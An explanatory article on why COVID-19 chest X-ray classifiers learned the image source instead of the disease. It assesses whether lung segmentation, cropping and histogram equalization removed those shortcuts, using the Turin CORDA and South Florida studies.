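# Lung segmentation and image preprocessing as fixes for shortcut learning in COVID-19 chest X-ray classifiers

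## Why the source of an X-ray gave away the label, and what the fixes were meant to do

Chest X-ray classifiers for COVID-19 are neural networks that estimate from a chest X-ray the probability that a patient has the disease. Research groups built many of them in 2020 and 2021 because the laboratory test for the virus was slow and in short supply, while most hospitals had an X-ray machine, often a portable one that staff could wheel to the bed. Published accuracies were frequently well above 90%, but performance often fell sharply on images from elsewhere. The most likely reason is that the COVID-19 images and comparison images in the training data came from different places, so a network could score well by learning to tell the places apart.

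Training adjusts a network's internal weights until its outputs match the labels on the training images. This procedure doesn't favour signs of lung disease over other features that predict the label. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to the disease is a shortcut. The shortcuts here come from source signal, which means anything in an image that reveals the hospital, archive or dataset it came from. Several groups tried to remove source signal by preprocessing every image before training and testing, which meant cutting it down to the lungs, evening out the grey levels and removing lettering.

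### How a mixed-source dataset arises

Early in the pandemic, there were few large X-ray collections from a single hospital with both infected and uninfected patients. Joseph Paul Cohen, a researcher in Montreal, had started the main public collection by gathering images from websites and publications. In *Unveiling COVID-19 from Chest X-ray with deep learning*, Tartaglione, Barbano and colleagues (2020) counted 108 positive and 29 negative frontal images in it. Because 29 negatives are far too few to train on, researchers took the rest from pre-pandemic archives.

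COVIDx is the best-known dataset built this way. Wang, Lin and Wong (2020), in *COVID-Net*, merged five public repositories to create it, with 13,975 images from 13,870 patients, and used it to train a network called COVID-Net. Only 358 of the images, from 266 patients, showed COVID-19. The 8,066 patients without pneumonia came from the RSNA set, which the Radiological Society of North America released for a pneumonia-detection challenge, using images from a US National Institutes of Health archive. The 5,538 patients with other kinds of pneumonia came partly from the RSNA set and partly from the Cohen collection, so this first version still had a little overlap between the sources of its classes.

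*Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* (Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen, 2022) describes a later two-class version of this mixed-source dataset. Every negative image comes from the RSNA set and every positive image from one of five other repositories, so knowing an image's source is enough to know its label. For most of the positives, the repositories include neither the image's origin nor how the diagnosis was made.

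The COVIDx project kept adding data. *COVID-Net CXR-2* (Pavlova, Terhljan and colleagues, 2021) used 19,203 images, 5,210 of them positive, and *COVIDx CXR-4* (2023) brought the total to 84,818 images from 45,342 patients. COVIDx was not unusual in how it was built. *Biases associated with database structure for COVID-19 detection in X-ray images* (Arias-Garzón, Tabares-Soto and colleagues, 2023) analysed 19 COVID-19 X-ray datasets and listed careless mixing of sources among their faults.

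Two X-ray archives can differ in many ways unrelated to the virus. Every X-ray has its own windowing, the setting that maps raw detector readings to shades of grey, and Tartaglione and colleagues warned that a network could sort images by such settings. Many images also have letters, dates, arrows and side markers burned into the pixels. *Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19* (Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) points out that these annotations can identify the machine, the operator, the hospital or the patient. Equipment on the chest is another cue, and *Classification of COVID-19 on chest X-Ray images using Deep Learning model* (2021) reports that about 30% of COVID-19 images show ECG leads.

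Positioning differs too, because very ill patients usually lie down and the beam passes from front to back (the AP projection), while healthier ones stand and the beam passes from back to front (PA), as *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* explains. Wang and colleagues concluded from an explanation method that COVID-Net relied mainly on the lungs, but DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found that networks trained on whole images used markers and positioning.

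### A network that detects only the source

Suppose hospital A supplies all the COVID-19 images in a dataset and hospital B supplies all the others. Researchers set aside 100 images from each hospital for an internal test, which uses held-out images from the same sources as the training images, and train a network on the rest. The network learns to recognise A's images, perhaps from a letter in the corner, but learns nothing about lungs. It still gets all 200 test images right by labelling A's images "COVID-19" and B's "no COVID-19".

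If 100 infected and 100 uninfected patients all come from hospital A, the network labels every image "COVID-19" and is right for half of them. If they all come from hospital B, it labels every image negative and is again right for half. In a class-swap test, the hospitals switch roles, with A supplying the negatives and B the positives, and the network misclassifies every image.

Real networks probably use both the source and the lungs. Suppose a network follows the source in 80% of images and the lungs in the other 20%, where it is right 70% of the time. Its internal accuracy is 80 + 14 = 94%. Accuracy drops to 40 + 14 = 54% when both classes share one source, and to 14% on a class-swap test. A network can therefore score 94% internally and still be almost useless in a clinic.

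Accuracy is a poor measure when one class is rare. On the first COVIDx, a program that always answered "not COVID-19" would have been right for 97.4% of the images. Most of the experiments therefore use four other measures:

- Precision is the share of the network's positive answers that are correct.
- Recall, also known as sensitivity, is the share of truly positive images that the network flags.
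- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only if both are high.
- AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive image receives a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance, 1.0 is perfect ranking, and anything below 0.5 is worse than chance.

In an internal test by Pavlova and colleagues, their network flagged 191 of 200 positive images and 6 of 200 negative ones. That gives a precision of 191/197, or 0.970, a recall of 191/200, or 0.955, and an F1 of 0.962.

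For the imaginary network that detects only the source, the measures come out as follows.

| Test images | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal: positives from A, negatives from B | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Both classes from A | 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Both classes from B | 50% | undefined | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class-swap: positives from B, negatives from A | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

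In the second row, precision of 0.5 and recall of 1.0 give an F1 of 0.67, which looks like modest skill even though the network has none. AUC does not have this weakness.

### The fixes, step by step

Masking and cropping both start with lung segmentation, which outlines the lungs in the image. Most groups did this with a U-Net, a network that labels every pixel of an image. Its first half shrinks the image in stages and extracts features. Its second half enlarges the result back to full size, and at each stage it also receives the first half's features at the same resolution, which keeps the outline sharp. The output is a binary mask, with 1 for lung and 0 for everything else.

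A U-Net needs example masks to learn from, and drawing them is slow. Teixeira and colleagues had masks for only some of their images, so they trained a U-Net on those images and three older datasets. They used it to predict the missing masks, redrew the bad ones by hand, and repeated the cycle until they were satisfied. Their final segmentation database had 1,645 images. After prediction, they cleaned each mask by deleting small bright specks, which mostly lay outside the lungs, and by widening and smoothing the border by 5 pixels.

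Two scores measure how well a predicted lung mask overlaps a reference mask. If P is the set of lung pixels in the prediction and T the set in the reference, the Dice coefficient is 2|P ∩ T| / (|P| + |T|), and intersection over union is |P ∩ T| / |P ∪ T|. If each mask has 100 pixels and they share 90, Dice is 180/200 = 0.90, while intersection over union is lower, at 90/110 = 0.82. Some papers instead report the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus intersection over union.

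Teixeira and colleagues' lung segmentation reached a Dice coefficient of 0.982 and a Jaccard distance of 0.035 on their test images. Dice was 0.991 on each of the three older datasets but 0.979 on the Cohen collection, whose reference masks include the area where lung and heart overlap. Neither score measures how much the segmented image reveals about its source, because a mask can match the reference perfectly and still keep pixels that carry plenty of information about the hospital.

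Lung masking multiplies the image by the mask, which sets every pixel outside the lungs to zero. Lung cropping uses the mask only to find a rectangle around the lungs. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (Dack and Dai, 2025) describes how to do this by combining the left and right lung masks, finding the smallest and largest row and column that contain a lung pixel, and cutting the image there without any margin.

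Cropping can remove image borders, text near the edge and much of the neck and abdomen, but the rectangle still contains the heart, the spine and anything else between or beside the lungs. Masking also blanks the shoulders, the heart and any lettering beside the chest. Tartaglione and colleagues wanted to use it particularly to remove embedded text and medical devices, because devices tend to appear in images of sicker patients. But an ECG lead often runs across the lungs, and masking leaves that part of it visible.

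**Histogram equalization.** This step deals with brightness and contrast. It remaps the grey levels of an image so that they spread evenly over the available range. Let N be the number of pixels, L the number of grey levels (usually 256), cdf(v) the number of pixels with value v or lower, and cdf_min the number of pixels at the lowest value present. The new value is

h(v) = round( (cdf(v) − cdf_min) / (N − cdf_min) × (L − 1) ).

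Suppose an X-ray image has ten pixels, four with the value 60 and two each with 70, 80 and 90. The cumulative counts are 4, 6, 8 and 10, so histogram equalization changes 60 to 0, 70 to 2/6 × 255 = 85, 80 to 170 and 90 to 255. If a second hospital X-rays the same chest with stronger contrast, the four values might instead be 20, 100, 150 and 240. The cumulative counts would be the same, so the two images would be identical after equalization.

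As the example shows, equalization cancels any difference in settings that shifts or stretches the greys while keeping their order. Tartaglione and colleagues had such differences in mind, since differently calibrated machines cover different ranges of grey and a network could learn the range. Equalization does not remove lettering or equipment, and it largely preserves the spatial pattern of the pixels, including noise and blur.

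Contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalization (CLAHE) applies the same idea locally. The algorithm divides the image into tiles, often eight by eight, and computes a separate remapping for each. Pixels between tile centres get a weighted blend of the neighbouring remappings, which avoids visible seams. In a nearly uniform tile, plain equalization would stretch a few greys across the whole range and amplify the noise, so CLAHE first caps the count in each grey bin. Suppose a tile has 64 pixels in eight bins, 40 of them in one bin, and the limit is 16. The algorithm spreads the surplus of 24 over all eight bins, three to each. The crowded bin ends up with 19 pixels, and the contrast boost at that grey level is about half of what it would have been. Unlike a single global remapping, CLAHE can even out differences that vary across the image, such as one side being darker than the other.

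The simplest way to remove burned-in text is to crop or cover the same part of every image, without detecting the text first. Pavlova and colleagues cut the top 8% off every image because embedded text is common there. Dack and Dai put black patches over the two top corners of their cropped images. Every image gets the same patches, so they can't reveal which archive an image came from. Both methods rely on a guess about where the text is, and they miss a side marker halfway down the image. Lung masking removes text more thoroughly, as long as none of it lies over the lungs.

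Most of the influential papers did not use lung segmentation. *COVID-19 Detection on Chest X-ray and CT Scan* (Costa, Silva and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the 100 most cited peer-reviewed papers on detecting COVID-19 from chest images, as ranked by Google Scholar on 12 July 2022. Lung segmentation was used in 25 of them, with automatic methods in 23 and manual outlining in two. The other 75 gave no reason for omitting it. These counts do not give a rate for X-ray papers alone, because 28 of the 100 papers used only CT scans and another 11 used both CT scans and X-rays. The Cohen collection, which has a shortage of negatives, was a data source for 55 of the papers.

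### When a fix has succeeded, and which test can show it

A fix works if the preprocessed image carries no information about its source beyond what the patient's disease already gives. With S for the source, D for the disease and Z for the preprocessed image, the condition is P(S | Z, D) = P(S | D). It includes disease because disease alone can help predict the source. If hospital A supplied 80% of the COVID-19 images and hospital B the other 20%, anyone who knows that an image shows COVID-19 can guess "A" and be right 80% of the time. Only accuracy above 80% on these images is evidence that they still carry a source signal. "Disease" has to include severity here, since one hospital may have X-rayed sicker patients than another.

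A blank image meets this condition, so the image must also keep enough signs of the disease for a network to detect it. Masks can also fail this second requirement. Dense pneumonia whitens the lung until it resembles the surrounding tissue, so a mask may leave out the white area and remove the signs of disease the classifier needs.

In a mixed-source dataset, the source and the disease both predict the label, so a high score on an internal test may come from either. A lower internal score after masking is also ambiguous, because the mask may have removed a shortcut, useful signs of disease, or some of both.

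A source-classification test checks directly whether images reveal their source. Researchers train a network to identify the source of an image instead of the disease, both before and after preprocessing. Success shows that source signal is present, though not that a disease classifier would use it, and failure shows only that this particular network found none. The result is harder to interpret when diagnosis and source are correlated, as Teixeira and colleagues acknowledge for their own data. Most of their COVID-19 images came from one source and most of the normal ones from another, so a network that recognised the disease would also identify the source quite well. On the two-class COVIDx, recognising the disease would be enough to separate RSNA images from all others without error. The test is easier to interpret when all the images have the same diagnosis.

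External tests, which use images from sources absent from training, come closest to clinical use. If accuracy holds up on images from a new hospital that supplies both classes, the network has learned something that transfers. A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, since the new patients may simply have milder disease. Public datasets also reuse one another's images, so a test described as external may not be. COVIDx contains the Cohen collection, for example, so testing a COVIDx-trained network on Cohen's images is not an external test. Even with new images, if the test set mixes sources and its negatives resemble the training negatives in grey levels or markings, the network can still use the old shortcut.

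The class-swap test is the hardest for a network to pass using a shortcut, because relying on the source now produces errors. A score well below chance is strong evidence that the network learned the source, since a network that simply could not recognize the disease would score around chance. The test requires two sources that each contain both classes. The two-class COVIDx is not enough by itself because its RSNA half contains no positives.

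## Turin, April 2020: equalization and lung masking applied together

In April 2020, Tartaglione and colleagues at the University of Turin made the first full case for preprocessing. They had noticed that the first COVID-19 classifiers used about 100 positive images from the Cohen collection and took most of their negatives from ChestXRay, an older archive of 5,857 images from a women's and children's hospital in Guangzhou, China. The group wanted to remove as many differences between the archives as possible before training.

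### The pipeline

Every image, whether for training or testing, went through the same three steps.

The first step was histogram equalization, to even out calibration differences between machines. X-ray contrast also depends on the patient's body, the detector and scattered radiation. A further transformation selects the range of raw values to display.

Next, Tartaglione and colleagues segmented the lungs with a U-Net and discarded the rest of the image, mainly to remove text and medical devices. They trained the U-Net on 138 images from a tuberculosis programme in Montgomery County, Maryland, and 662 from a hospital in Shenzhen, China. About half of the 800 images showed abnormalities, but none showed COVID-19. They blurred each mask with a radius of 3 pixels to avoid a hard edge around the lungs. Finally, they scaled the intensities to between 0 and 1, which adds little once equalization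 has evened out the range.

The paper gives no Dice score for the masks, so it is unclear how well a U-Net trained on other diseases outlined lungs whitened by COVID-19. Also, if the steps ran in the order listed, equalization used the whole image, including borders, text and abdomen, so the greys inside the lungs depended partly on areas the mask later removed.

### A hospital that supplied both classes

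The group also had data that most others lacked, a new dataset called CORDA with 447 X-rays from 386 patients at the Città della Salute e della Scienza hospital in Turin. All the patients had come in with fever or respiratory symptoms between 16 and 30 March 2020 and had taken a swab test. The swab results were positive for 297 images and negative for 150. Both classes came from one radiology unit within two weeks, so a classifier could not tell them apart by recognising the hospital.

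CORDA still contained shortcuts. In *Detection and prioritization of COVID-19 infected patients from CXR images*, Barbano, Berton and colleagues (2024) broke down a later, larger release by type of machine. Of the images from this hospital, 129 of the 145 taken with digital detectors were positive (89%), compared with 233 of the 400 taken with the older plate-based method (58%). A network that recognised the machine type would have had a modest advantage even within a single hospital. The labels were also imperfect, because the best reported accuracy for swabs, as cited by Tartaglione and colleagues, was 73.3%.

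CORDA had about twice as many positives as negatives, so the group balanced the classes by adding negatives from other datasets. One training set combined 207 positive and 105 negative CORDA images with 102 negatives from ChestXRay. Another used 102 negatives from the RSNA set instead. The group warned in the preprint that a network trained with only healthy people as negatives may learn to separate healthy from unhealthy lungs without learning anything specific to COVID-19.

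### Changing only the negatives

The main experiment used a ResNet-18, a fairly small, standard 18-layer image network. The group pre-trained it on ChestXRay to classify pneumonia, then trained it on CORDA plus ChestXRay to detect COVID-19. They tested it on held-out CORDA images combined with negatives from different archives. The 90 positive test images always came from CORDA, so any change in the score between these tests came from the negatives.

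The paper's main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, where specificity is the share of truly negative images that the network labels negative. Guessing gives 0.5 however unequal the classes are. The second measure, the diagnostic odds ratio, is

[sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity / (1 − specificity)].

The diagnostic odds ratio compares the odds of a positive answer for an infected patient with the odds for an uninfected one, and a value of 1 means the answer carries no information. On CORDA alone, the published scores imply that the classifier flagged 79 of 90 positives and 34 of 45 negatives as COVID-19. The odds are 79/11 = 7.2 for the infected and 34/11 = 3.1 for the uninfected, so the ratio is about 2.3.

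These are the results for the ResNet-18 pre-trained on ChestXRay, with the full pipeline applied to every image:

| Training data | Test data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORDA + ChestXRay | CORDA + ChestXRay | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 122.67 |
| CORDA + ChestXRay | CORDA + RSNA | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 2.26 |
| CORDA + ChestXRay | CORDA | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 2.32 |
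| CORDA + RSNA | CORDA + RSNA | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 122.64 |
| CORDA + RSNA | CORDA + ChestXRay | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 2.47 |
| CORDA + RSNA | CORDA | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 2.67 |
| CORDA | CORDA | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 1.64 |

In the first three rows, sensitivity stays at 0.88 while specificity falls from 0.94 to 0.24. The network labelled ChestXRay images as negative, but it labelled about three quarters of the negative images from Turin and from the RSNA set as positive. It had mostly learned to tell ChestXRay images from everything else, and it could still do so after equalization and masking.

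The split is even sharper in the first row, but the overall scores obscure it. According to the paper's list of dataset sizes, this test had 45 negatives from CORDA and 45 from ChestXRay, which doesn't fit the published scores. The network got only 11 of the 45 CORDA negatives right, so even if it had got every ChestXRay negative right, specificity could not have exceeded 56/90, or 0.62. The published scores do fit a test set with 624 ChestXRay negatives, of which the network got 621 right. That gives a specificity of 632/669 = 0.94, an odds ratio of 122.67 and an F1 of 0.77, all as published. If this reconstruction is right, the network recognised over 99% of the negatives from Guangzhou (ChestXRay) and 24% of those from Turin (CORDA). With the stated 45 and 45, balanced accuracy would have been at most 0.75.

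Pre-training on ChestXRay, which might have taught the network to recognise that archive, does not explain the result. A ResNet-18 without any pre-training still fell from 0.91 on its own test set to 0.51 with RSNA negatives. Larger networks fell too, ResNet-50 from 0.88 to 0.53 and DenseNet-121 from 0.87 to 0.57.

ChestXRay consists of children's X-rays, so a network could distinguish its images from those of adults by anatomy, which equalization would not change. But the network trained with RSNA negatives failed in the same way, with 0.90 on its own test set and 0.58 on CORDA, so the problem was not confined to ChestXRay.

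It is less clear how much of the failure was due to shortcuts rather than the difficulty of the task. The network trained only on CORDA, with 231 images and no borrowed negatives, also scored 0.56. Pre-training on the RSNA set instead raised this to 0.67, the best ResNet-18 result on CORDA. With so few images, a network may fail to learn the signs of disease, and masking may have removed some of them. Radiologists would also miss many cases, since Tartaglione and colleagues cite a study in which X-rays had a sensitivity of 69%. The evidence for a shortcut is therefore the gap between the two kinds of negatives, since the low scores on CORDA don't prove that a shortcut displaced useful knowledge of the disease.

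### The t-SNE plots

The group also looked at the features the network had learned. A network computes a long list of numbers for each image before classifying it. The t-SNE method plots each list as a point on a plane and is designed to place similar lists close together.

In the first plot, from the network trained on CORDA plus ChestXRay, the ChestXRay images formed a group clearly separate from the CORDA images, whose positives and negatives were on the same side. Because every ChestXRay image is negative, Tartaglione and colleagues considered whether the network had separated the archives by detecting COVID-19. To check, they compared CORDA with the RSNA set, which is also all negative, in a second plot from the same network. This plot showed no clear clusters, although a network that detected COVID-19 should have separated the RSNA images from the CORDA positives.

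A t-SNE plot is weak evidence on its own, because the method distorts distances and the picture can change with its settings. Here it is consistent with the specificity scores. But the second plot does not show that preprocessing made RSNA and CORDA images indistinguishable, because this network was never trained to separate them. The network that was trained to do so separated them easily.

### A perfect score on 15 images

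Several earlier papers had reported near-perfect results on the Cohen collection, and the Turin group reproduced them. They trained a ResNet-18, pre-trained on ChestXRay, on 98 positive and 24 negative Cohen images and tested it on another 10 positives and 5 negatives. It classified all 15 correctly, for a balanced accuracy of 1.00 and an infinite odds ratio. On CORDA, its balanced accuracy was 0.56, with a sensitivity of 0.91 and a specificity of 0.20.

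Some of this drop may have little to do with shortcuts. The perfect score was weak evidence, because five correct answers out of five are compatible with a true specificity below 0.5 (the 95% confidence interval starts at 0.48). The training set also had four positives for every negative, which may have biased the network towards positive answers. But the result shows that applying the full pipeline to both datasets was not enough to make the network work in Turin.

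COVID-Net, trained on the same collection, had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the 15 images and 0.55 on CORDA. It made the opposite mistake, labelling almost every CORDA image negative, with a sensitivity of 0.12 and a specificity of 0.98. Its odds ratio of 6.68 was well above the ResNet-18's 2.56, but the odds ratio is unstable when one kind of error is rare. A specificity of 0.98 means about one false positive among 45 negatives, and a second would have roughly halved the ratio.

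The choice of negative test images can also make a classifier appear to transfer to new hospitals when it does not. A ResNet-50 trained on the Cohen images scored 0.56 on CORDA alone and 0.55 on CORDA plus RSNA, but 0.85 on CORDA plus ChestXRay. Its only exposure to ChestXRay was in pre-training, without COVID-19 labels.

### The missing comparison without preprocessing

All of these scores come from preprocessed images, so they show that source signal survived the pipeline but not how much the pipeline removed. Measuring that would require the same experiments on unprocessed images. Tartaglione and colleagues write that they ran those experiments, and that performance on datasets other than the training one "gets even worse" without preprocessing.

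They give numbers only for a network pre-trained and trained on CORDA plus ChestXRay. Without preprocessing, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.73 and an odds ratio of 8.31 "on CORDA". They compare this with 0.91 and 122.67 for the preprocessed version, but those scores are for the combined CORDA and ChestXRay test set.

The journal version of September 2020 does not clear this up. Tartaglione and colleagues kept the sentence almost unchanged, and the full results in the appendix are all for preprocessed images. In the published review record, none of the three reviewers asked about the comparison.

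Read literally, "on CORDA" means the Turin images alone. The preprocessed network scored 0.56 there. On that reading, preprocessing lowered the score by 0.17, the opposite of what the authors claim. This is possible, since masks can cut away diseased lung and unprocessed images contain more for a network to use.

If 0.73 instead refers to the combined test set, preprocessing raised the score from 0.73 to 0.91. But on this internal test, recognising ChestXRay images improves the score, so removing that shortcut would normally lower it. The rise could mean that the pipeline made ChestXRay images easier to recognise, or that the unprocessed network had trained poorly. It would not show better performance on other datasets.

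Neither reading supports the claim. The group may have had other results that did, but the paper doesn't include them. It also never tests equalization and masking separately, so even a clear benefit would not have shown which step was responsible. A more informative experiment would have trained networks on CORDA plus ChestXRay with no preprocessing, with each step alone and with both, and compared their specificity on Turin and RSNA negatives.

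Tartaglione and colleagues are more cautious in their conclusions. They call the removal of text and devices a first step, and suggest that larger and more varied datasets could help with differences in machine settings, age, gender and ethnicity. Equalization was already meant to deal with at least some of the differences in machine settings, so they evidently did not expect it to remove them all.

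In the group's next paper, *A two-step explainable approach for COVID-19 computer-aided diagnosis*, Barbano, Tartaglione and colleagues (2021) wrote that diagnosing COVID-19 directly from X-rays "might be currently infeasible", citing small datasets and selection bias. They instead trained a network to detect 14 general findings, such as fluid or an enlarged heart, on CheXpert, a collection of about 224,000 X-rays. A second classifier then used the network's output to diagnose COVID-19. On the Turin images, the two-step method raised the ResNet-18's balanced accuracy from 0.67 to 0.71, and a DenseNet-121 reached 0.75.

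## Cropping to the lungs and testing on unseen hospitals

The Turin results did not show whether better images would have helped, since the Cohen collection consisted largely of pictures copied from websites and publications. A group based mainly at the University of South Florida found a similar problem in its own early study, which had reported an AUC of 0.95 using 102 COVID-19 images and 102 images of other pneumonia. Many of the COVID-19 images had come from PDF files, at reduced resolution and after unknown processing. In *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) started again with better-documented images, cropped them to the lungs and tested the networks on images from hospitals absent from training.

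### Six sources and a rectangle

The 655 positive images came from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain, a medical school in Hannover, Germany, and the University of Arkansas. The 1,069 negatives, all pneumonia cases from before the pandemic, came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) archive, Stanford's CheXpert collection, and PadChest, also from the Valencia region. The group chose pneumonia because it is the condition hardest to tell from COVID-19, so a network could not succeed just by separating healthy from unhealthy lungs. But each of the six sources supplied only one class, so this was still a mixed-source dataset.

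The group used a U-Net to outline the lungs and cropped each image to the rectangle around them. They rejected an image if the U-Net's mask was blank or the crop was less than half the size of the original. They scaled the grey levels to a common range of 0 to 255 but did not equalize them.

A rectangular crop around the lungs still includes the heart and spine. Because the lungs narrow towards the top, the upper corners also include parts of the shoulders and sometimes a side marker. Ben Ahmed and colleagues say only that cropping "mostly" removed the lettering. Differences in contrast, noise and sharpness also remain, because they affect the whole image.

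One advantage of cropping over masking is that it keeps whitened lung, as long as the mask finds the outer limits of the lungs. If the mask misses a large white area at the edge, the rectangle shrinks too, and the rejection rule may discard the image. The group doesn't report how many images it rejected from each source, and uneven rejection could change which patients remain. Cleaning can also introduce cues of its own. *SilverLining* (2026), a paper on removing shortcuts from images, warns that networks can learn the pattern of removal.

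### A suspiciously high score

For the first experiment, the group mixed images from all the sources and trained on 434 positives and 430 negatives. They used a ResNet-50 pretrained to classify ordinary photographs, froze nearly all of it and trained about 184,000 weights, most of them in new final layers. This left the network little room to learn new features for X-rays.

It still reached an AUC of 0.997 on held-out images, with a sensitivity of 96.2% (3 of 79 positives missed) and a specificity of 98.7% (4 false alarms among 303 negatives). The group found the AUC "suspiciously high", given how hard the task is for radiologists. *Current limitations to identify covid-19 using artificial intelligence with chest x-ray imaging* (López-Cabrera, Orozco-Morales and colleagues, 2021) cites two studies in which radiologists had sensitivities of 57% and 65%.

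The mixed test was also easier than it looks. Its negatives were 51 NIH images and 252 CheXpert images, with none from PadChest, so the network never had to distinguish Spanish positives from negatives from the same region, which were technically the most similar to them.

### Two pairs of sources

The group then trained two networks, each on one source per class, and tested both on the remaining sources. The first was trained on German positives and NIH negatives, and the second on Spanish positives and PadChest negatives, which one team had prepared in the same way. In the table, each pair of numbers lists positives first, then negatives.

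| | German positives, NIH negatives | Spanish positives, PadChest negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 233 / 283 | 272 / 293 |
| Internal test images | 10 / 20 | 38 / 59 |
| Internal AUC | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| External test images | 287 / 660 | 230 / 619 |
| External AUC | 0.38 | 0.63 |

The perfect internal score comes from only 30 images. The external score of 0.38 is much more precise. A standard approximation gives it a 95% interval of about 0.34 to 0.42, which is clearly below chance.

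A network can score below chance only if it relies on a feature that was associated with COVID-19 in training but is associated with pneumonia in the new sources. Here the reversal happened by accident, whereas a class-swap test creates one deliberately.

The first network labelled 88% of the CheXpert pneumonia images as COVID-19, but only 51% of the Spanish COVID-19 images and 68% of the Arkansas ones. Something made the CheXpert images, which came from Stanford, look more like Hannover's COVID-19 images to the network than the Spanish and Arkansas COVID-19 images did. CheXpert supplied 414 of the 660 external negatives, so its results had a large effect on the overall score.

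The experiment can't identify the feature. Grey levels are a good candidate, because the Hannover files contained raw detector values and the group didn't equalize the images. Patient position is another. *Artificial Intelligence applied to chest X-Ray images for the automatic detection* (Arias-Londoño, Gómez-García and colleagues, 2020) used many of the same archives. In that study, 74% of the CheXpert pneumonia images were AP views, compared with 35% of the NIH images, most of which showed no disease. A network that classified AP views as COVID-19 would misclassify many of the CheXpert images.

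Severity could also explain part of the reversal. When a COVID-19 patient had several X-rays, Ben Ahmed and colleagues picked the session with the most severe disease. If the German patients were sicker than the NIH ones, the network may have learned that very white lungs mean COVID-19 and then flagged severe pneumonia at Stanford. Very white lungs would be a real sign of disease, but they wouldn't help tell one pneumonia from another. But severity alone would be unlikely to produce a perfect internal score, so source signal probably accounts for much of that score.

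The second network did worse than the first on its internal test but better on the external one, as one would expect if the two Valencian sources differed less and so left fewer shortcuts to learn. Ben Ahmed and colleagues suggest that this network may have learned some clinically relevant features, but they attribute most of its performance to confounders.

The comparison between the two networks is not controlled, because the positives, the negatives and part of the external test all changed. The Spanish positives were more varied, coming from 11 hospitals and more than 20 devices according to Arias-Londoño and colleagues. That variety alone might have improved the external score.

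Some of the 0.63 may also come from shortcuts rather than signs of the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee warn in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that the same shortcut can work in both internal and external data. For instance, AP views may be more common among COVID-19 patients in many hospitals. Ben Ahmed and colleagues suspected something similar because the second network got 88% of the Arkansas images right and the first only 68%. This is weak evidence because the Arkansas images were all positive, so a network that labelled everything COVID-19 would have scored 100%.

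The group published the work in a journal in May 2021 as *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021). It reports the same AUCs, with p-values of about 10⁻⁷⁰ and 10⁻⁸¹ for the gaps between internal and external performance. Those p-values are hard to interpret because they come from McNemar's test, which compares two sets of answers on the same images, and here the images differed. The journal paper is more careful about causes. It says that there were too few sources to attribute the gap to source differences alone, and that X-rays of the same patient from two hospitals would help settle the question.

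### Fine-tuning on new sources

As a remedy, Ben Ahmed and colleagues also took the network trained on German and NIH images and trained it further on 80 Spanish positives and 80 CheXpert negatives. Accuracy rose from 51% to 98% on the Spanish positives and from 12% to 94% on the CheXpert negatives. They suggested that the extra training had helped the network ignore signs of an image's source and use meaningful features.

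A simpler explanation is that the network learned a new shortcut. In both the fine-tuning data and the test, the positives came from Valencia, Spain, and the negatives from Stanford, so the test was now internal. A network that could tell Valencia images from Stanford images would do very well. It also seems unlikely that 160 images could teach a network enough about the disease to take it from worse than chance to far better than radiologists. Testing the fine-tuned network on Arkansas and PadChest images, which it had still not seen, would have been more informative, but the group reports results only for the two sources added in fine-tuning.

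To see what the network was using, the group applied Grad-CAM, a method that produces a heat map of the image regions that most raise the score for a class. A network's last convolutional layer produces a set of small grids, each recording where some feature occurs. Let A_k be the k-th grid and y the score for the class. Grad-CAM gives each grid a weight w_k, the average of ∂y/∂A_k over its cells, and computes

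heat map = max(0, Σ w_k A_k).

With a ResNet-50 and a 224 × 224 pixel image, the heat map has only 7 × 7 cells, one for every 32 pixels in each direction, which makes it hard to distinguish the edge of a lung from a marker beside it. The group called its results inconclusive and said it could not tell whether the network still used shortcuts. The high accuracies therefore show that a network can adapt to new sources, but not that it learned anything medical.

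### Whole images, boxes and masks on the same data

The study's main limitation is that the group never repeated it without cropping. The results show that plenty of source signal remained in the cropped images, but not how much cropping had removed. The nearest comparison comes from DeGrave and colleagues, who trained on whole images from the same two Valencian collections. López-Cabrera and colleagues list the AUCs from that work as 0.995 internally and 0.70 externally. The cropped images gave 0.96 and 0.63. The networks and test sets differed, so the lower scores don't show that cropping did harm, but there is no sign that it helped either.

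Arias-Londoño and colleagues did make the comparison, though only with an internal test. They collected 8,573 COVID-19 images, almost all from two Spanish sources, and about 74,000 images of normal chests and other pneumonia, almost all from US archives. They trained a modified COVID-Net on three versions of this dataset. The first used whole images. The second used a square around the lungs, which keeps more of the surrounding image than a tight rectangle does. The third used the same square but removed everything outside a slightly widened lung mask.

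All three versions included histogram equalization. In the masked version, the group equalized only the lung area, so that the tissue outside could not influence the greys inside. These are the F1 scores, in percent:

| Class | Whole image | Lung box | Masked lungs |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 93.0 | 81.4 | 78.6 |
| Other pneumonia | 93.4 | 84.9 | 87.4 |
| Normal | 97.2 | 93.1 | 95.7 |

For COVID-19, cropping to the box lowered the score by 11.6 points, and applying the mask lowered it by another 2.8. Most of the useful information that preprocessing removed was therefore outside the box, where there is little lung but often lettering. The whole-image networks had probably used shortcuts there. But cropping also changed the scale and framing of every image, so shortcuts may not explain the whole drop.

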